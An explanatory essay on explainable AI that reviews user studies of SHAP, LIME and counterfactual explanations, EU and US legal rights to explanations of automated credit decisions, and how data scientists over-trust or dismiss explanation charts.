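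The latest favourable evidence concerns counterfactual explanations. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (April 2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues had 236 online participants estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanations and another got SHAP scores. A third saw a counterfactual with exact values, describing a similar house that the AI would value at €50,000 less. The fourth saw a counterfactual with a range for each feature, such as a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of exactly 95.

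While the AI's prediction and the explanation were on screen, only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people with no explanation, though the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI's help was taken away, no group was significantly better than another at estimating the price or guessing what the AI would predict.

In the last round, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI estimate the price or estimate it themselves. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations, but only when all ten features of the house were visible. When three features were hidden, every group chose the AI most of the time and the explanations made no significant difference.

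More reliance may have improved the estimates on average, because people in all groups tended to make larger errors by themselves than when they let the AI decide. But people chose which houses to estimate themselves, so the two sets of errors may come from houses of different difficulty. Röber and colleagues also used the same model throughout, without varying its accuracy, so they cannot tell whether people with ranges relied on the AI when it was accurate or just relied on it more. Relying on it more would have been overreliance on houses where it was badly wrong.

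Help designed for a specific task has shown more promise. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a task that stands in for matching scientific papers with reviewers. Participants who saw text highlighted by standard explanation tools mostly thought the highlights were useful, but they made significantly worse decisions. The researchers then highlighted passages in each candidate document that resembled the paper to be matched. Participants did better with these highlights than with the model's score alone or with the standard tools. The new highlights pointed to the evidence a person would need to make the match, rather than explaining the model.

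### What the fraud analysts asked for

Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts after the second experiment. One said explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking, but only if they regularly agreed with experience. Another stopped reading explanations that made no sense and got faster. The third checked them carefully and expected to get faster as trust grew.

The analysts wanted explanations that they could easily check against the rest of the data or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier purchases, which a list of feature scores does not show. One analyst asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling, but the explanations in the experiment added another panel to read.

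The analysts' goals also change. Managers may want faster reviews around Black Friday, or assign an analyst to expensive purchases or to one region, but the SHAP explanation of a given score stays the same. A list of six features also cannot show that nothing is wrong anywhere, which analysts have to see before they approve a purchase. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which used simulated users to study the same kind of fraud review, reports that analysts consider all features about equally important when they find no sign of fraud.

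For the purchases that are hardest to judge, the data may not contain the information analysts need. Senior analysts sometimes ask the customer whether they made the purchase. A red entry for a new delivery address can explain a high score, but the analyst still has to find out whether the customer has moved.

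## A refused phone contract and the legal test of a clear explanation

Fraud analysts can ignore a useless explanation and look at the purchase, but people refused by a model rarely have anything else to look at. EU law entitles many of them to an explanation they can understand. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained what this right requires on 27 February 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

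In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused to give a customer, CK, a phone contract or to extend it because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit checks. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

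The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. There were also signs that the information was wrong, because her score suggested very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down as too great a risk for a contract of €10 a month. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it evidently did not describe the calculation behind the refusal.

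The ruling was final, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the company had sent CK nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to say exactly what the company owed her, and it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
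- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the law required this much disclosure.

### From a right to contest to a right to understand

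The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The Court of Justice of the EU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

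The judges first compared the law's wording in different languages. The equivalent of "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish, and they decided that these meanings complement one another. "Logic" becomes something like "procedure" in Czech and "principles" in Polish. They concluded that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result.

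Their main argument came from the purpose of the right. People subject to a fully automated decision may ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. CK could not effectively give her point of view or contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it. An explanation therefore has to be good enough for the person to challenge the decision, and the GDPR separately requires it to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

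This rules out much of the expert's list as a sufficient answer. The CJEU held that a company must find simple ways to tell people the criteria behind a decision, however complex its model. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet the test, since neither is concise and intelligible. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

The word "actually" matters as much as the demand for clarity. If the Vienna court finds that profiling took place, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the profiling that led to the refusal and why its result differed from the one based on equal weighting. The test thus requires a faithful and intelligible explanation, whether or not CK finds it plausible.

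The judgment is less clear about how much a company must say about each piece of data. It requires that people can understand which of their personal data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the longer phrase fits better with a duty to explain a procedure. If CK wants to check that the data are correct, she can use her general right to see them.

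A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow this. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, welcomes the ruling as a first step but notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

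### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals against the test

The CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the CJEU did not assess any explainability tool. A comment by the CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, makes the connection to counterfactual explanations by citing Wachter and colleagues.

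The applicant in the toy loan model has a risk of 27, and the lender refuses anyone above 20. Her three possible explanations do unequally well:

| What the test asks for | SHAP chart | LIME output | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data the lender used | Yes, if the chart lists every feature | Only the features LIME keeps | Only the features that change |
| How the lender actually used them | In part: shares of the score, without the cut-off | In part: the weights of an approximate model | Hardly |
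| Clear to a lay reader | Doubtful | Doubtful | Usually |
| How different data would have changed the result | No | Roughly | Yes, for the changes listed |

Showing her the SHAP values of 14 and 8 would tell her which two facts counted, but she could easily draw the wrong conclusion from them. If the lender's limit were 16, a low card balance would bring her risk down to 15 and she would get the loan. But if she subtracted the balance's SHAP value from her score, she would get 19 and think paying down the card was pointless. The line LIME fitted earlier would also mislead her, since it predicts a risk of 16.7.

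The counterfactual is correct but leaves out other things the applicant might want to contest. Dun & Bradstreet's factors apparently included sex and address. If a lender's model also used them, the lender could truthfully write that a lower card balance would have been enough, and mention neither. The applicant would know how to get the loan next time, but not that she might have grounds for a discrimination claim.

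A few sentences could satisfy most of the test. The lender might write: "We used two facts, your payment record and your card balance. We estimated your risk at 27% and refuse anyone above 20%. Your estimated risk would have been 9% with no missed payment, or 15% with a low balance. If either fact is wrong, please tell us." The lender doesn't need SHAP or LIME for this, because it gets the numbers by running the model again. With 200 features, the letter would be harder to write because the lender would have to group them and choose which changes to report.

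Some designers already divide the work between tools this way. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) proposes SHAP logs of every card transaction for auditors and counterfactuals for customers who dispute a blocked payment. From its sample message, the customer learns that the payment would have gone through if it had been under £120 and in the right country. A thief with the card could use the same information to get a payment through, so a bank may have good reason to be vaguer about fraud than about credit.

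Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. We expect judges to set out the facts, the rules and an argument connecting them, not to report which neurons fired when they decided a case. They also cannot just say that an expert witness told them the answer, and Górski would hold a bank that buys in a credit score to a similar standard. This would improve the letters, but a bank can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why the model refused someone, like the earlier letter about "employment stability". The requirement to describe what the company actually applied guards against this, so the company would have to give a faithful account of the decision as well as a justification.

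### Specific reasons in American law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to name the principal ones. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It normally has 30 days to send the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four.

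The reasons can be brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An American applicant therefore gets an answer within weeks, whereas CK had been in dispute for more than five years when the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna. But the American answer may contain much less than the CJEU's test requires, and the lender need not say what would have changed the outcome.

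### Turning attributions into reason codes

Lenders produce these notices with reason codes, which are labels for sentences written in advance. With a scorecard, the lender can see which factors lost the applicant the most points. With a complex model, the lender can use feature attributions instead. A program computes the SHAP values for the refused applicant and discards the features that helped her. It then groups related features, ranks the groups and looks up a sentence for each of the top four. Regulation B's sample form includes phrases such as "excessive obligations in relation to income".

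Grouping features can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose five features about card use each add 3 points of risk and one about missed payments adds 10. Missed payments come first when the features are ranked separately, but grouping the five card features puts card use first with 15 points.

The choice of reference group matters even more. For scorecards, the commentary suggests comparing the refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the toy model, the people who only just pass have a missed payment and a low card balance, and their risk is 15. When our applicant is compared with them, her card balance has a SHAP value of 12 and her missed payment has a value of 0, so the notice would give her balance as the only reason. When she is compared with someone with a clean record, her missed payment has a value of 14 and comes first. Both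 notices are accurate, but the first points her to her card balance, which she can change.

The notice also leaves out the sizes of the effects, the cut-off, the features in her favour and any interaction between features. She would read "missed payment" and "high card balance" without learning that fixing either one would have been enough. Because the notice gives only standard phrases, she cannot misread the 14, but an error in the attribution is harder to spot. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research group, tested explanation tools for use in such notices with Stanford researchers in 2022. Some tools identified features that mattered to the model's predictions, but quality varied and no tool was best on every test.

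### The withdrawn circular

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said that lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use, however complicated the model. A lender cannot defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. The CFPB added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for the more opaque models. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase from the sample form when that phrase did not reflect the real reason.

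The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders' duties remain, because the circulars only gave the bureau's reading of the law to the agencies that enforce it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and the duty to disclose scores comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Refused applicants can still sue. Lenders no longer have a clear official statement that complexity is no excuse, but the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no exception for complex models.

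### Did the EU postpone its newer right to an explanation?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision is not fully automated. The duty to explain falls on whoever uses the system, so CK would have put her question to the phone operator. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

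On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the new regulation does not amend it.

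But Article 86 may be of little use before December 2027. The EU has postponed the section containing the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The EU also postponed the duty of AI providers to give their business customers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Without that information, a phone operator may be unable to explain a score it has bought from a provider. The Act covers systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would keep an old, unchanged scoring model outside Article 86 indefinitely.

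Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that, for credit, the applicable rule is in the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. But it excludes ongoing services that customers pay for in instalments, which probably includes CK's phone contract, so she would still have to rely on the GDPR. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

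## Data scientists who misread SHAP and data scientists who ignored it

When a company owes a refused customer a faithful explanation, it usually asks its data scientists, who often use SHAP. Three related studies, published in 2020, 2024 and 2026, examined how well practitioners understand SHAP's output. Many accepted charts they could not explain, while others, mostly people with more experience, gave the charts little weight, partly because they could not explain them either. Harmanpreet Kaur, now at the University of Minnesota, worked on all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

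### Faults that few participants found

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong when they build models. They then watched eleven data scientists work with a model that had the same problems. Each participant got a notebook (an interactive document for running code) with a dataset, a trained model and one explainability tool. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

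Five participants had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so people can read it without a post hoc tool. The two models were about equally accurate. Every participant received a printed tutorial on their tool.

| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
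| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the researchers replaced the age with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared once as a category and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours appeared in four coarse bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | The researchers asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
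| Too few cases | The researchers asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The questions about outdated data and too few cases nearly gave the problem away. The other four problems were in the data, and participants had to spot them in the charts. The 11 participants did so in 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as spotting a problem. Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

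The altered ages produced a spike at 38 in the age chart. The chart was faithful to the model, which did predict higher incomes for people of exactly that age, and engineers hope to get this kind of clue from these tools. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The test was bound to agree because it used the same altered ages.

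### What the axis shows

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. They showed respondents ready-made charts, asked questions about them, and asked what each axis represented. On every chart, one axis showed a score, which for SHAP is how much a feature moved a prediction.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of overall importance |
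|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

These figures combine the users of both tools. People who misread the scores often took them for the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. GAM users answered questions about their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding, which supports the case for models that people can read directly.

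The researchers had rearranged the feature names for about half of the respondents so that the least influential features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, yet they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, while the remaining two-thirds thought it was ready. One respondent who saw the rearranged charts made up a story about a married, college-educated white employee and wrote that it "makes actual sense".

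Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trust these tools. Their participants took charts at face value and came up with reasons for odd results. Some trusted a tool because it was popular, and others because its charts were new to them. Respondents also expected too much of the tools, such as automatic checks for social bias.

Participants in the watched sessions did not report high trust in the tools, however. Their average trust was 3.7 beforehand and 3.9 afterwards, on a questionnaire that normally runs from 1 to 7. Most of the survey respondents who wanted to deploy the model relied on intuition and past experience rather than a careful reading of the charts. They may have trusted the model too much, but they were closer to ignoring SHAP than to over-trusting it. Respondents with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy.

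In *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the observed sessions with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING, using home-equity credit data. Nine of the ten noticed the spike caused by missing values, compared with four of eleven in the original study. They did no better on the other faults: two noticed the redundant features, one the duplicate categories and one the arbitrary bands. No one cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it, and the average rating for deployment was only 2.85 out of 7, partly because the model was not very accurate.

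Baghele found under-use in five participants and over-trust in three, but the two can be hard to tell apart. One ING participant called the spike "interesting", wondered why it was there, gave the top rating for both understanding and reasonableness, and moved on. Baghele counted this as under-use. Kaur and colleagues counted a very similar remark about age 38 as over-trust, though that data scientist also noticed something strange and did not follow it up.

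### Settling for a good enough answer

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, proposed that this behaviour stems from bounded rationality: people have limited time, information and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough. Someone ordering food from an app may pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu. This is usually harmless, but a similar shortcut can do harm when someone is interpreting a model. In the paper's example, a practitioner considers what would reverse a model's prediction that a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic would survive. Raising the passenger's age to 70 sounds right, because the charts show that older people were less likely to survive. But it would not reverse this prediction, because the passenger is in first class.

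The researchers randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. The data again had the altered ages and the redundant education features. One group had an ordinary notebook without ready-made explanations, two had charts, and two had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google, in which users can change a case and see the new prediction.

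| Set-up | People | Time on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 min | 59.2% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 min | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 min | 42.4% | 3.5 |
| Interactive dashboard with a GAM | 22 | 3.3 min | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| Interactive dashboard with SHAP | 23 | 4.6 min | 41.7% | 4.7 |

Every group with a tool was about four to six times faster than the group without one, but 15 to 18 percentage points less accurate. Their scores look even worse compared with the 40% expected from random guessing, since the researchers counted two of the five options for each question as correct.

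People with charts believed they had understood everything quickly, and they often picked the answer that looked most obvious in the chart. People without charts read more documentation and wrote more code. They could still find links to tools and click on hints, one of which showed the chart that the other groups had from the start. So the problem may be less the charts themselves than receiving them before doing any work. The interactive dashboards took more effort than the charts and produced no better answers. One user complained that they required "too many clicks for one small change".

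Previous experience did not stop people from settling on an answer too early, though it made them slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right. People who were less confident, and who suspected errors in the data, tended to be more accurate. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were confident they understood the charts read them better. Perhaps practitioners can tell whether they can read a value off a chart, but not whether they understand the model behind it.

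Bounded rationality is a plausible explanation for these results, but some of the SHAP group may have been guessing in order to finish rather than settling for a reasonable answer. The researchers defined three of the five options in each question as "plausible", so a random guesser would choose a plausible one 60% of the time. The SHAP group did so 55% of the time.

### Experts and novices with the same charts

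In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied how experience changes the way people use SHAP. They first advertised in machine learning forums on Reddit and on LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of these people knew less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers dropped them and recruited practitioners through university newsletters, industry groups and trusted contacts instead. The 2024 experiment had also advertised on social media, so some of its participants may not have been the practitioners they claimed to be.

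The final sample had 12 experts and 11 novices. Each spent a little over an hour with a notebook containing data on the Titanic's passengers, a boosted-tree model that predicted who survived, a SHAP tutorial and several kinds of SHAP chart. They explored the data while thinking aloud, answered ten multiple-choice questions and gave an interview.

Experts began by asking what the data were for and what they expected to find. They studied one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest and used SHAP to check ideas they already had. Novices started from the charts, reading each one closely and asking what the colours and axes meant, and went back to them before answering. They also spent 12.1% of their time on the tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts.

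Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the result does not show that novices are better, but it does suggest that experience gave no clear advantage. Many of the questions asked participants to interpret SHAP charts, which favored people who had studied them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found something similar. People with no tutoring experience followed AI suggestions more than experienced tutors did and were more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

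The novices treated SHAP as ground truth. One called the charts more "accurate than their own intuition". Unlike the experts, novices generally did not check the charts against the data. One novice misread a correct chart, remembering it as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and used this to judge whether a prediction made sense. About three-quarters of the women in this dataset survived and only about a fifth of the men.

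The Titanic dataset is a poor choice for testing whether people trust a chart too much, because many people know that women and children had priority in the lifeboats and may answer correctly without using the chart. It is also a standard exercise for beginners in data science. Baghele had similarly rejected the census data because it was popular and SHAP's documentation used it. Naqvi and colleagues also did not plant faults in the data, so they inferred over-trust from what novices said and did rather than from faults the novices missed.

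The labels "expert" and "novice" are also loose. The researchers meant to count people who scored 67% or more on the knowledge test as experts, but they reclassified some people when an interview suggested otherwise. By my count of the published scores, eight of the 23 participants would have been in the other group based on their score alone, including a "novice" with 93.55%. The researchers made these changes before the main task, so the results could not have influenced them. All participants were between 21 and 30, and the experts averaged just under two years of job experience. The study therefore compares people early in their careers with people even earlier in theirs, and its findings may have little bearing on a data scientist with 15 years in credit risk.

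*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) also provides weak evidence for this. Ten novices and ten experts used SHAP and two simpler charts. Novices were more satisfied with the explanations, and experts more often found them incomplete, but the overall difference could be due to chance.

### Which of the experts' complaints are sound

The experts gave three main reasons for distrusting SHAP. They could not tell how it computed its values, they thought simpler plots would answer the question, and they blamed it for faults in the data or the model.

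The complaint about the calculation is a fair criticism of the charts. One expert looked at a value of −0.86 and said, "I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope." The value is a contribution to the prediction, not a slope. For a boosted-tree classifier, SHAP by default measures contributions in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the scale on which the model adds up its trees. A contribution of −0.86 cuts the odds of survival by more than half, but its effect on the probability of survival depends on the starting probability, as with a logistic regression coefficient. The value also compares this passenger with an average over a reference group. The chart doesn't explain any of this, though readers need to know it to use the number.

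The values are not arbitrary, however. The formula is public, and anyone can check that the values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. The same expert also worried that a model with too many tree nodes could overfit, and that small changes could then alter the explanation. That worry is sensible but mainly concerns the model, because a faithful explanation ought to change if retraining produces a different model.

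Whether a simpler plot is enough depends on the question. One expert said that instead of looking at SHAP values he "would just plot the age distribution". That plot is better for finding out how old the survivors were, but it doesn't show what the model learned about the passengers. If the model has picked up an error, as it did with the age of 38, the analyst has to examine the model as well. The experts criticised the complicated charts but still preferred them to the simple bars, which one called "too simplistic". One favourite was a table comparing a passenger with similar people who had different outcomes. Novices preferred the bars and called the denser charts "cluttered" and "noisy".

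The experts were mostly wrong to blame SHAP for faults in the data or the model. Some charts showed signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers. Several experts took this as further evidence against SHAP, but a faithful explanation of a flawed model should show its flaws. Only two of the twelve recognized that the problem was in the model and that the charts had helped reveal it. The others had some reason to be suspicious, because SHAP itself can produce odd values, and it takes further tests to tell whether SHAP or the model is responsible. But an expert who rejects a chart without testing it may miss a warning about the model.

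### Why over-trust and distrust can have the same cause

People who don't know what a SHAP value means can't judge whether a surprising one is reasonable, so they have to rely on something else, such as the tool's reputation or their own expectations. Two participants who used SHAP in the 2020 sessions reacted in opposite ways. One admitted, "I didn't fully grasp what SHAP values were", but reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. The other couldn't work out how SHAP had calculated its scores, became sceptical, and eventually stopped using it.

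A single misreading can also lead one data scientist to trust SHAP too much and another to trust it too little. Suppose both make the applicant's mistake in the toy loan model and read the missed payment's value of 14 as the amount her risk would drop without it. One passes the figure on to her. The other reruns the model without the missed payment, sees a drop of 18 and decides that SHAP is broken, even though SHAP values do not measure that drop.

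Ignorance is only part of the explanation. In the 2024 experiment, people with a more accurate idea of what their tool could do were about as likely as others to settle for a plausible answer. Some distrust also comes from understanding. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies in which 818 non-experts saw explanations of loan models from SHAP, LIME and three other tools. When a model was biased, the people who understood it better trusted it less, mainly because they noticed the bias. When the researchers made the model fairer, trust rose. Those participants had a good reason to distrust the biased model, and revealing such reasons is one purpose of an explanation. Most of the Titanic experts distrusted the tool.

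### What might help

In 2020, Kaur and colleagues proposed interactive tools that would let users ask follow-up questions, along with designs that slow people down. In the 2024 experiment, two existing interactive tools tired people without making them more accurate. *Interpretability Gone Bad* therefore recommends tools that require moderate effort from users. Such tools could help people form a question before showing them an answer, combine charts with writing code, and make uncertainty visible. This approach follows the example of the group without ready-made explanations, which gave better answers but took about 15 minutes longer. A busy team may not be willing to spend that extra time on every check.

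Naqvi and colleagues would give experts and novices different help:

- Experts would get shortcuts and direct access from their own code. They could also open up the calculation, see how the values change under different settings, and compare SHAP with a method they trust.
- Novices would get prompts to check a chart against the raw data, a guided route through the charts, and technical details that appear gradually.

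They also suggest that teams make use of the difference between the two groups. Team members could write down what they think a chart shows before discussing it, so that a sceptical senior colleague does not silence a novice who has spotted something. They could also keep a log of their disagreements. No one has tested this in the study's setting, where every participant worked alone.

Training has to go beyond reading a tutorial. Participants in the 2020 survey had one, and hardly any could describe the axes afterwards. The Titanic novices got better at reading the complicated charts during a session, which the researchers attribute to having to think aloud. The session lasted only an hour and there was no comparison group, but the idea is easy to try. A trainer could ask people to say what a SHAP value implies about a passenger whose details have been changed, then have them run the model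 and compare.

The axis titles would be even easier to change. In the 2020 survey, the SHAP charts used the title "Shap value", and nearly half of the respondents could only repeat the titles of some charts. A title such as "change in log-odds of survival, compared with the average passenger" would give the unit and the comparison. Kaufman and colleagues found that people understood models better when charts stated the size of each feature's effect, which suggests that clearer labels would help practitioners too.

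## When an explanation contradicts what people expect

A model that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative counted the word "problems" as a sign of a positive one. This reflected a real pattern, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", and the model weighed each word separately, ignoring the words before it. The word "fit" counted as a sign of a negative review, because customers mention it when a part did not fit, and few people praise a product merely for fitting. A data scientist who saw "problems" marked as positive in a chart might well conclude that something had gone wrong, as most of the Titanic experts did when SHAP gave odd results.

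Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied how people react to an explanation that is correct but looks wrong. For each of five product categories, they trained a logistic regression on 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews. They read the words' weights directly from the models, so no post hoc tool could have distorted them. They then chose 200 influential words whose direction, positive or negative, people would probably guess wrongly or be unable to guess. To choose them, they used a language model's guesses in place of people's. On 600 other words, the model's answers correlated closely with those of participants (0.91).

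The 300 participants, recruited online, each saw four words. For each word, they decided whether it pointed to a positive or a negative review, listed situations in which a customer would use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Fifty of them worked without help and got the direction right half the time, no better than chance. They both got the direction right and accepted the word as evidence in only 25% of their answers, although removing any of these words made the models significantly less accurate.

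Participants easily listed 3,447 reasons, of which 3,030 were examples of what a reviewer might write. Another 347 relied on a word's meaning or usual use, such as "heavy means sturdy". Few people considered why a reviewer would mention something at all (56 cases), although that is the right kind of reasoning for "fit". One of them observed that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

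All participants had to give reasons for the direction they had chosen, even if it was wrong. The researchers counted a reason as valid if it suited product reviews, included the word and matched the chosen direction, so a valid reason could support a wrong answer. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Hendrik Schuff and others highlighted words in reviews at random, and participants made up reasons for those as well.

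The other five groups had one or two further kinds of explanation. The first was a pie chart showing how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. The second listed 25 reviews of each kind. The third listed common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems" for positive reviews and "problems since" for negative ones. The table shows which groups did significantly better than the group without help.

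| What people saw | Direction right | Direction right and word accepted | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | Not quite | Yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People given only the pie chart answered correctly but could not say why, and they found the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without help did. People given only the phrases had reasons for both directions, so they still had to work out which use was more common. People given both had the reasons and could see which use was more common, and they also rated the system more highly. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

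This is good evidence that a further explanation can help people accept a correct but puzzling one. However, every word in the main task was useful, so the right answer to the question about evidence was always yes. Qu and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the same tools would help people reject a word that the model ought to ignore. They warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour superficially.

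### Why a model rated asthma patients as safer

Some surprising patterns are true but still dangerous to act on. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several models that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk than others. Doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, and this treatment, not the asthma, brought their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), one of the researchers, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

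The researchers had planned to use the predictions to decide who could be treated as an outpatient, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS summary of a talk. A model that had learned the asthma pattern might have kept asthma patients out of hospital, even though their low death rate depended on being treated there. Checking its predictions against past patients would not have exposed the danger, because the past asthma patients had received intensive care.

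The most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. The researchers could have tried to correct the asthma problem, but they were more worried about harmful patterns that the rules had not revealed, so they used a logistic regression on patients instead of the neural network.

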